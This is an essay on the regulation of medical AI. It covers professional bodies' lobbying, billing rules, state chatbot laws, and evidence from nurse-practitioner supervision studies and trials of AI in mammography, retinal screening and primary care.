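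Insulin-dosing software is more like the photo editor than the X-ray reader, because the patient sees the result on a screen every five minutes and has usually spent years learning what the numbers mean. Good results with OpenAPS and Loop are therefore weak evidence for the open release of software that looks for cancer. If the X-ray reader misses a tumour, the patient goes home reassured and may recommend the hospital. The software's reputation would be a reliable guide to its accuracy only if somebody followed thousands of patients for years, which a hospital or a national registry could do but an online forum could not.

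Many uses fall in between. If a blood-pressure program renewed the wrong dose, the patient could discover the mistake within weeks using a home cuff, but the cuff would not show that the drug was harming a kidney or a fetus. An open version might be reasonable for a well-informed adult who measures their own pressure and has regular blood tests, but much riskier for everyone else who could download it.

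The argument from personal choice is harder to apply to children. Parents build many of these systems for children who are too young to agree to the risk. But parents already decide how much insulin a small child gets, and without such a system, a tired adult often has to do the same calculation in the middle of the night.

### What public code did not prevent

The largest recent failure of open-source software involved a small component called Log4j, which programs use to record their own activity. In December 2021 the public learned that an outsider could take control of many computers by getting a program to record a certain kind of text. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, had been in the published code since 2013. Anyone could have found it in those eight years, but people assumed that somebody else was reading the code. A few volunteers did most of the upkeep, even though many large companies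 used Log4j.

The volunteers published a fix quickly, then had to publish more because the first was incomplete. Many organisations did not know they had Log4j because it was inside products they had bought. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer. A faulty dosing component could spread through dozens of hospital programs in the same way. Component lists like the one Tidepool gave the FDA would help manufacturers find out whether they were affected.

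Reputation can also fail as a safeguard. In 2024 a trusted contributor to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux computers, turned out to have planted a backdoor. The contributor had done useful work for more than two years and had gained the authority to publish new versions. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the cause before the altered version had spread widely. Public code made that investigation easier, but the discovery owed a lot to luck.

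### The same programmer under different rules

Programmers have less freedom when their software could endanger people. Aviation authorities must approve the software that helps to fly an airliner, and they expect more testing for parts whose failure could bring the aircraft down. The FDA expected similar discipline from Tidepool. A programmer needs no licence to work on a game or an insulin pump, but only the pump's software needs clearance. Part of the contrast between medicine and software therefore comes from comparing dangerous uses with harmless ones.

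In medicine, too, anyone may publish a textbook, a diet plan or a treatment guideline without asking a medical board, and physicians share much of their knowledge this way.

Software history therefore supports a limited form of open release, in which anyone may write medical AI but the product is checked before it treats people who cannot judge it. The practice acts would still be a barrier to a cleared product that diagnosed or prescribed by itself. Tidepool Loop avoids that problem because a clinician prescribes the system and sets its starting limits. The software can then change insulin flow up to 288 times a day without needing a clinician's approval.

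## What professional bodies have lobbied for and against

An AI product that diagnosed or prescribed by itself would usually need a change in the law, and lawmakers considering such a change will hear from physicians' organisations. Fooken and colleagues' economic model predicts that these organisations will support AI that helps with paid work and oppose AI that replaces it. The organisations' past positions fit this prediction in some cases but not others, and concern for safety could also explain many of those positions.

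### Computer-aided mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check, and Medicare began paying for it in 2001. The AMA's billing code took effect in January 2002 as an "add-on", according to AuntMinnie's *New CPT code could open door for greater CAD adoption*, so a practice could bill for the software on top of its usual fee for the mammogram. The model predicts that radiologists would welcome this kind of AI, because it added a second payment without replacing their paid reading.

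Use of the software rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. Medicare paid $19.13 each time, or an estimated $19.5 million in 2003, which would cover about a million mammograms. By 2016 more than 92% of American facilities that offered digital mammography had such a system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

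*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared mammogram readings made with and without computer-aided detection software. Across more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, the software improved no measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Earlier research had linked the software to less accurate readings and more biopsies.

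Radiologists could have believed in the software without thinking about the $19 from Medicare, though a critic would say the payment was why they kept using something that didn't work. The software had done well on sets of test images, and a second look sounds prudent when missing a cancer is such a serious mistake.

The push for Medicare coverage came largely from manufacturers, who saw it as critical to early sales and lobbied Congress for it. The American College of Radiology (ACR), radiologists' main professional body, had recently opposed a similar payment. Late in the Clinton administration, Congress considered higher Medicare payments for new mammography technology, chiefly digital mammography. Two manufacturers and a breast cancer charity supported them, but the ACR wrote to the House against them, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors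 and ACR*. The ACR said that nobody had independently shown the technology to be better, and that passing the measure could suggest that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decided what was medically appropriate.

The details of the bill make the ACR's position look less selfless. Medicare paid $69.23 for an ordinary screening mammogram, including $26.31 for the professional's work. The bill would have paid $155 for a digital one, including only $25 for the professional. The rest would have gone to whoever owned the machine, so radiologists who owned their equipment stood to gain a lot, while those who only read the images would have earned slightly less for each one.

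### Radiologists and autonomous reading

In June 2020 the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology. They were responding to an FDA workshop that discussed software able to identify normal scans without a radiologist. They wrote that such AI "should not be implemented at this time", according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

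The letter's arguments were about safety. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and published research suggested that algorithms often did badly on mixed groups of patients. Nobody had a reliable way to check that an algorithm kept working over time. A radiologist also considers the patient's history and notices things nobody asked about, such as a lung nodule on an X-ray taken for a broken rib. The societies wanted the FDA to wait until existing software was in wider use and had a record of working safely under supervision.

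The societies made an exception for autonomous AI that looks for signs of emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons and sends its findings straight to the patient's care team. They thought this might save lives, since radiologists often mention such findings in reports that nobody acts on.

This is very close to what the model predicts. Software that clears normal scans removes a paid reading, whereas software that looks for osteoporosis on scans a radiologist has already read does not, and may lead to more scans. But mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. If the software wrongly clears a scan, no one looks at it again. If it misses osteoporosis on a trauma scan, a radiologist has still read the scan, and the patient is no worse off than without the software.

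The societies' later lobbying is harder to explain as a response to lost reading fees. In March 2021 they urged the federal health department to reject a proposal to exempt several kinds of radiology software from FDA review before sale, according to the American College of Radiology's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021). This was AI software that helps radiologists detect disease or decide which scan to read first, so a profession interested only in its reading fees should have been glad to get it sooner and more cheaply.

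A manufacturer later asked the FDA for a narrower exemption, which would let a company that already had clearance for one radiology software product sell others without a new review. RSNA (2026) opposed it because radiology software can miss a finding without any sign of failure, and because a company that has built a good mammography program may still build a bad one for lung nodules.

American College of Radiology (2026) set out conditions in case the FDA granted the exemption, rather than asking for outright rejection. It wanted manufacturers to supply the exempted software only to sites where the main users could interpret the images without it. It also wanted them to make their products compatible with an independent national registry that tracks performance, and gave its own registry as an example. Some of the members the college consulted worried that less checking by the FDA would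 mean more unpaid work for radiologists, because insurers do not pay practices separately for checking that AI works. They also worried about their liability and about whether software without FDA clearance could still get a permanent billing code.

These conditions would protect patients from users who cannot spot the software's mistakes. They would also stop family doctors from using the software in place of a radiologist, and bring business to a service the college runs. The college suggested that if the software were limited to experts, the FDA could stop requiring proof that it improves their readings and instead assess its standalone accuracy. Computer-aided mammography is a good reason to reject that proposal, because the software did well on test images but then failed to help the experts who used it.

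### The sedation machine

Sedasys, a machine made by a Johnson & Johnson company, threatened anaesthesiologists' fees more directly. It gave the sedative propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies and similar examinations of the upper gut. It followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, but it let a nurse and a gastroenterologist use a drug labelled for use only by people trained in general anaesthesia.

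The machine tracked the patient's oxygen, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was awake enough to squeeze a handset when they heard a sound or felt a vibration. If oxygen saturation fell to a warning level of 92%, the machine paused the propofol and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or their oxygen became dangerously low, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

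An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 in favour of approving Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anaesthesia device, The Hospitalist reported. The FDA refused at first because the company had not compared the device with propofol given by people trained in anaesthesia. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which had argued against the device before the panel, welcomed the refusal. Its concerns included a lack of safety data and limits on what the sensors could measure, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's ASC Review.

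The FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) reports that colonoscopy patients on the machine had less severe oxygen shortage and recovered faster than patients given the usual sedatives by a nurse, but more often became more deeply sedated than intended. The agency therefore required an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available. The company could get this restriction lifted through two further studies, but either a single unanswered alarm among 866 patients or two emergency rescues by anaesthesia professionals among 7,430 would keep it in place.

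Tobe, in *Sedasys a robotic anesthesiologist*, put the cost of Sedasys at about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist, and wrote that the anaesthesiologists' society had lobbied against the machine for years. After the FDA approved it, the society set up a committee to review the agency's restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision and training (Becker's ASC Review, *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*). A session at the society's 2013 annual meeting offered members advice on integrating Sedasys "in the safest and most efficient fashion" (Newswise, 2013).

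Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016 because of poor sales, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). Critics of the profession often blame anaesthesiologists. The US National Science Foundation's *Case study* lists their opposition among the causes, along with the small number of procedures the machine could be used for and a safety feature that let the machine lower the dose by itself but not raise it.

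In *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, the anaesthesiologists Mahmoud and Mason (2018) blame the product. They write that its dosing schedule was too slow for busy clinics and that neither patients nor doctors were satisfied with moderate sedation, the deepest level for which it was approved. The machine threatened their profession, so they have an interest in this explanation, but the limits they describe are in the FDA's approval. The company was also restructuring its device business at the time and had placed the machine in only a handful of facilities, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

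The price comparison also overstates the machine's savings. Many clinics had no anaesthesiologist to replace because a nurse already gave older sedatives. In clinics that did have one, the anaesthesiologist usually billed the insurer separately, so the clinic would have paid for the machine while the insurer kept the saving. A small clinic without an anaesthesia professional would have had to bring one in before it could use the machine. That requirement suited anaesthesiologists, but it followed from a risk that the trial had found. Weak demand is probably enough to explain the failure, though the society's lobbying may have delayed approval and contributed to the restriction.

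### The eye test that won a payment code

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients skip them. In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI test that detects this damage without an eye specialist. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph the retinas, and the software determines whether the patient should see a specialist.

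This test is autonomous AI, yet the AMA's panel gave it a permanent billing code, which took effect in 2021. Physicians could already bill under another code for interpreting retinal photographs remotely, so the profession had accepted a direct competitor to one of its own services. Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company behind the test, set out a method for pricing such AI in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022). One co-author, Michael Repka, handled government affairs for the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Another, the radiologist Ezequiel Silva, has chaired the AMA's committee on Medicare fees.

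Eye specialists had less to lose than radiologists, because the test mostly reaches people who would otherwise not be examined, and those found to have damage become the specialists' patients. Family doctors gained a new service to bill for.

But the eye test is also easier to defend on safety grounds. It checks for one disease, while a radiologist reading a chest X-ray might find a tumour, a fracture or a misplaced tube. So the difference between the two specialties' positions does not show which reason mattered more.

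### How physicians influence prices

A billing code gives a service a name, and Medicare then has to decide what it is worth. It gets advice from another AMA committee, usually called the RUC, which has about 30 members, most of them chosen by specialty societies. When a service needs a price, the relevant society surveys its own members on how long the work takes and how hard it is, then proposes a value to the committee. The committee sends a recommendation to Medicare, which makes the final decision. Medicare's basic formula, before adjusting for local costs, is:

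fee = (physician's work + practice costs + malpractice insurance) × conversion factor

The three items in brackets are measured in points, which the conversion factor turns into dollars. In 2026 it is about $33.40 per point for most physicians. The work of reading a single-view chest X-ray is worth about 0.18 points, or $6. The AI eye test has no points for physician work because no physician interprets the photographs, so its fee covers only the practice's costs, including the software.

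Medicare follows most of the committee's recommendations. In *Industry Input in Policymaking* (2019), David Chan and Michael Dickstein tested whether this favours specialties that share financial interests with committee members. They measured the overlap between the kinds of work billed by committee members and by the specialties proposing a price, since those who bill for the same work gain from the same increases. A one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap raised the price by 10%.

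The survey evidence behind the closely affiliated proposals was also weaker, but private insurers followed the resulting prices more closely than other Medicare prices. Chan and Dickstein suggest that members who know a field may bring useful knowledge that the surveys miss. For example, a radiologist on the committee may favour radiology but also know better than the other members how long a scan takes to read.

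Physicians also compete with each other for this money. If new or higher values would add more than $20 million to Medicare's yearly spending on physicians, the law requires offsetting cuts. A high price for an AI service can therefore lower what Medicare pays for an ordinary visit, so physicians who will never use the AI have a reason to resist it.

Even assistive AI may become less attractive to physicians if Medicare adjusts fees for the time AI saves. For 2026, Medicare cut the work points by 2.5% for most services that it does not price by time, on the grounds that physicians become more efficient. The AMA opposed the cut. Fooken and colleagues' model holds fees fixed, so the practice keeps whatever AI saves. If the fee for an X-ray instead falls as fast as the time it takes to read, the practice gains nothing from using AI.

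### Lobbying money

The AMA has spent more than $20 million a year on federal lobbying in recent years, making it one of the biggest spenders in Washington. This total is a poor measure of its lobbying on AI, because the AMA also lobbies on Medicare fees, insurers' refusals to cover care and much else. Federal disclosure reports list the issues and bills an organisation lobbied on, but don't divide the money between them.

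Better evidence comes from the states, where physicians have long fought over what nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do. *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (McMichael, 2017) found that states were more likely to keep restrictions on these clinicians when physicians' groups spent more on politics. Spending by groups representing hospitals, which employ many of these clinicians, had the opposite effect. The effect of political spending is hard to measure because groups spend most where they expect a fight, but the finding supports the view that organised physicians can keep cheaper competitors out.

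AI companies might have more success than nurses did. Hospitals would probably support them for the same reason they supported nurse practitioners, and large technology companies can outspend most medical societies.

### State laws on titles and tasks

California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care. The ban covers chatbot output as well as advertising, and the relevant licensing board can enforce it. Assembly member Mia Bonta wrote the bill, and the California Medical Association and the union SEIU California supported it.

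A chatbot that openly describes itself as software does not violate AB 489 by answering a medical question, though the state's practice act may still apply. Like the certification Friedman preferred, AB 489 protects only titles. It restricts physicians' competitors very little unless they depend on being mistaken for physicians.

Illinois went much further in August 2025 with a law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. State representative Bob Morgan sponsored it, and the state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling and notes, and may use AI-drafted treatment plans if they review and approve them. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

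The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material, but it has no exemption for a chatbot that has done well in a clinical trial. The company behind Ash, a mental health chatbot, blocked users in Illinois and urged them to write to their legislators. It complained that the law had banned products like Ash and left general chatbots free to cause harm. This is a serious safety objection, because a distressed person who cannot use Ash may talk to a general chatbot instead. Social workers kept a competitor out, but they were also responding to reports that chatbots had encouraged vulnerable people to hurt themselves.

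A New York bill, S7263, would cover many more professions. It would make companies liable if their chatbots give "substantive responses" in at least 13 licensed fields, including medicine, law and engineering, even if they use a disclaimer. The bill reached the state senate's floor calendar in February 2026. In *New York Wants to Ban the AI That Outscores Doctors*, Tan (2026) argues that it protects "guilds" and harms people who cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer. Tan has interests of his own, since he runs Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

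By Tan's own account, however, the guilds had little to do with the bill. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, and two of the other three senators behind it represent the Working Families Party, and the president of the state's largest union federation supported the package of bills it belonged to. Gonzalez described the package as a way to protect workers from their employers' use of AI, so worries about jobs can lead to limits on medical AI even without physicians' support. Tan adds that the AMA was not calling for bans on AI that patients use directly, though in April it asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions.

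### What the record can show about motive

Motives are hard to infer from these cases because AI that works without a physician removes both the physician's fee and the person who might have caught its mistakes. A radiologist could have supported the 2020 letter because of either worry. The studies of fees and political spending show that physicians have influence over the rules, which they could use to protect their income or their patients.

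The more useful cases are those where protecting fees cannot fully explain a profession's position. Radiologists opposed looser rules for software that helps them, and eye specialists supported a test that works without them. Both may still have had financial motives, since radiologists could have wanted to avoid unpaid checking and eye specialists could have wanted new referrals. But if financial motives can explain both support and opposition, they are little help in predicting which position a profession will take.

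Comparing countries would be a better test. If salaried radiologists, such as Denmark's, accepted autonomous reading of normal X-rays much sooner than fee-paid American radiologists did, given the same software and evidence, fees would be the likely reason.

Professional bodies can be held to the conditions they set. In 2020, radiology societies said that autonomous AI would have to be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced. If good trials show that it is and the societies still object, their critics will have a much stronger case. The AMA's June 2026 principle that AI should assist and not decide is harder to defend as a judgement about safety, because it does not specify what evidence would change the AMA's position.

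## What studies show when physician supervision is reduced

Most of the evidence on reduced physician supervision concerns nurses. Over the past 25 years, many American states have let nurses give anaesthetics, diagnose illness or prescribe drugs without a physician's oversight, and economists have studied the effects on patients. Trials of AI are newer, and in most of them a clinician still made the decisions.

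### Nurse anaesthetists

In the United States, both physicians called anaesthesiologists and specially trained nurses give anaesthetics. Medicare used to pay for a nurse's anaesthetic only if a surgeon or an anaesthesiologist supervised it. In November 2001 it began letting state governors opt out of this rule, and by 2005, 14 governors, mostly in rural states, had done so.

Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, examined 481,440 hospital stays for surgery between 1999 and 2005. They counted deaths in hospital and seven kinds of complication, adjusting for age, sex, race and the difficulty of the anaesthetic. The baseline was patients of anaesthesiologists who worked alone in states that kept the supervision rule. Before the rule changed in the opt-out states, patients there whose nurse worked without an anaesthesiologist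 had 0.65 times the baseline odds of dying. Afterwards they had 0.69 times the baseline odds, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Their odds of complications were 0.80 times the baseline before the change and 0.81 times afterwards.

Dulisse and Cromwell recommended that Medicare drop the supervision requirement everywhere. But opting out had changed little in practice. The share of operations in which a nurse worked without an anaesthesiologist rose by about five percentage points in both groups, from 17.6% to 22.5% in the opt-out states and from 7.0% to 12.0% in the others. In those operations the required supervisor was the surgeon, and surgeons already left most decisions about the anaesthetic to the nurse. The study is therefore good evidence against largely nominal supervision, but weaker evidence about supervisors who check the nurse's work.

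The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Summary of research studies comparing anesthesia professionals* (2015) objects that the nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study and that it did not adequately account for how sick the patients were. The society has its own interest here, but it is right that finding "no difference" is much easier than finding a difference. Only about 6,000 of the hospital stays involved a nurse working without an anaesthesiologist after a state had opted out. Roughly 120 of those patients would have died in hospital from all causes. If anaesthetics normally killed one patient in 10,000, and the lack of supervision tripled that, there would have been about one extra death, too few to detect.

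### Comparing states before and after a change in law

States have stopped requiring physician supervision of nurse practitioners at different times, so economists can compare states that changed their laws with states that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emergency visits fall from 50 to 44 per 1,000 people in a state that drops the requirement, and from 52 to 49 in states that keep it. Visits would probably have fallen by three anyway, so the economist attributes the other three to the law.

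Comparing states that changed their law with states that did not works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the new law. Economists check whether the trends matched in earlier years, but something else may have changed at the same time as the law. Several states let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision at about the time they expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which would also have brought in more patients.

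Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016) that stricter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3% to 16%. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, so physicians had a financial reason to oppose it. Kleiner and colleagues found no sign that independence worsened quality or safety, but slightly worse check-ups would hardly affect outcomes such as infant mortality.

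The findings on access and health are less consistent. In *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that independence led to more routine check-ups, better care, and fewer emergency visits by patients with conditions that good primary care can usually control. Fooken and colleagues, however, cite Smith (2022), who found no evidence of a change in the number of patients treated.

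A more recent study, *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025), found less favourable results in survey data from 2010 to 2019. After nurse practitioners gained independence, patients with three or more chronic conditions saw them more often and primary care physicians less often. Diagnoses of high blood pressure, diabetes and arthritis rose. People rated their own health slightly lower, and the sickest used emergency departments more, though hospital admissions did not change. Nurse practitioners may have found diseases that had gone unnoticed, and people may feel less healthy once they have a diagnosis, but Ahn could not rule out overdiagnosis or poor treatment. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found, by contrast, that parents reported better health for their children after the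 reforms.

Even a perfect comparison of states would combine two effects. Nurses might treat some patients slightly worse than a physician would have, while helping others who would have seen nobody. A state's average outcome could then improve even though patients who lost their physician were worse off. The same could be true of autonomous AI, so it matters whether a patient would otherwise see a physician or get no care.

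### Nurses in place of physicians

The best recent evidence of harm comes from the federal hospitals for military veterans, which began letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision in December 2016. *The Quality of Care Provided by Advanced Practice Nurses*, a review of earlier research by the Evidence-based Synthesis Program for the same hospitals, had detected no difference in deaths, hospital admissions, health or quality of life. The reviewers warned that the evidence was too weak to rule out a difference.

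In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022, revised December 2025), Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million visits to veterans' emergency departments. Staff tend to give nurse practitioners the healthier patients, so a simple comparison with physicians makes nurse practitioners look better than they are. To avoid this, Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at similar times but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. A patient who arrives when more are on duty is more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to the patient's illness.

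Seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician lengthened the emergency visit by 11%, raised its cost by 7% and raised preventable hospitalisations over the next 30 days by 20%. The effect on deaths was not statistically significant, with a plausible range of 3.4 fewer to 1.1 more per 1,000 patients. Nurse practitioners' lower wages did not cover the extra cost. If they saw a quarter of all emergency patients, the hospitals would spend a net $129 million more a year. The increase would be only about a fifth of that if those patients were the least complex quarter.

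The AMA publicised the longer stays and additional hospitalisations in *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, but Chan and Chen also found that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Differences within each profession were much larger than the average difference between them. This supports testing each clinician or AI system on its own results, since profession is only a rough guide to performance.

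Chan and Chen compared nurses working independently with physicians, so they did not measure what a physician adds by reviewing a nurse's decisions. Their study is a closer parallel to AI that replaces a physician than to AI that a physician checks. Its results also suggest using AI for simple cases first, because the gap between nurses and physicians was smaller there.

### AI that screens eyes and breasts

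Retinal screening is the best-tested use of AI without a clinician's review. In the trial behind the FDA's 2018 authorisation, staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of people with diabetes who had no known retinal disease. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild damage (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%) (Abràmoff et al., 2018).

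Later use of the AI test has also increased the share of patients who get examined, which accuracy figures don't measure. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered the test at a clinic visit had an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. A test that misses 13% of cases can still find far more disease than referral to a specialist whom most patients never see. It would take many years to establish whether the test prevents blindness.

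The largest trial of AI in screening took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. The software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the rest. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

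Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial still met its goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

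The Swedish trial had a much better result than American radiologists got from the older software that marked their mammograms without improving accuracy. But a radiologist still read every image in the trial. Its result supports replacing the second reader, and most American mammograms are read by only one radiologist.

Evidence on AI reading alone comes mainly from old images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's software with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The software caught 54% of the cancers that emerged over 39 months of follow-up, and the human reader caught 44%, but the software would have flagged about nine more healthy women in every 1,000. The researchers also ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold for flagging a mammogram because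 the images there differed from the old ones. The American radiology societies had warned about this kind of problem in 2020.

### Language models with real patients

Mammography software performs one defined task on one kind of image, whereas a clinician in general practice first has to work out what to investigate. The strongest trials of language models in general practice come from Kenya and Nigeria, where many patients see health workers who are not physicians.

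Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an early study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested in a trial whether patients did better with the tool. They randomly gave it to about half of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 of the chain's clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but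 this difference could have been due to chance. The tool improved the officers' notes and treatment plans, and cost about four cents per patient.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in a fifth of cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The experts thought the officers' choice to follow or ignore it was justified only 28% of the time.

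*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favorable assessment of the advice itself. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the comments were helpful.

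Outside physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's suggestions on tests and drugs were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's own choices as towards them, and the workers were hardly better than chance at picking the good ones. The workers dropped some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections.

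A reviewer or model that sees only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to ask. The model's advice improved somewhat when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded. This limitation is a reason to distrust studies that grade AI on written records. However, both trials took place in 2025, and today's models are much stronger.

### Would AI do better without the physician?

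In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and three co-authors base their case against keeping physicians involved on the claim that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, it also beats the two working together. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a little arithmetic. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that a physician corrects, and w the share of the AI's correct answers that the physician wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

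e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a physician corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes and changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the physician's review lowers the error rate to 8.8%. If a better AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same physician's review raises the error rate to about 3.4%. Review increases errors whenever the AI's own error rate is below 6.25%.

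Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence that Emanuel and colleagues rely on. A 2024 analysis pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results significantly worse when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. This weaker result suggests that the physician adds nothing, not that the physician does harm.

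Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people, especially experts, tend to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. The second is the loss of skill they warn about, which seems to have already affected some endoscopists.

Much of their evidence that AI is already better comes from simulations and written cases:

- Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, took histories in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians who judged them rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human physicians.
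- OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty physicians managed 16% on a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial with real patients, a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin for type 2 diabetes reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care.

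The insulin trial is the most convincing of these because it involved real patients, but the task was narrow and the patient's glucose readings showed whether each change had worked. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated, and that some studies since 2024 still found physicians equal or better. They write, as quoted by epocrates, that their conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable". Two co-authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

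The physician Vinay Prasad replies that in the studies that favor AI, a human expert has already assembled and checked the case, while real patients leave things out and contradict themselves. Prasad adds that AMIE scored only 56% with 100 real patients, though that figure measures something different from the simulation ratings. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to decades of hospital improvement efforts in which better scores on measurable steps often failed to make patients healthier. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as an example, since the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

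Owens reported that Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but Emanuel and colleagues' prediction is about thinking tasks in some kinds of care, and they accept that physical procedures still need people.

The argument also depends on which cases physicians review. If they review only the cases the AI flags as uncertain, they have fewer chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The Swedish trial worked roughly this way, using software to select the cases that a second radiologist would read. The calculation also counts a harmless change and a fatal overdose as equal mistakes.

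### Harms too rare to have shown up

Nobody yet knows how often autonomous AI would cause a rare but serious injury in general practice. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospitalisations to the tool. But when a harm never occurs among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about one in 1,600, or more than 6,000 injuries across ten million visits. The table gives the most harm that each study could plausibly have missed.

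| Study | Kind of work | Who made the decisions | Harm the study could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Narrow: reading mammograms | Radiologists with AI | One extra interval cancer per 3,200 women |
| Agweyu and colleagues | General primary care | Clinical officers with AI | One serious injury from the AI per 1,600 patients |
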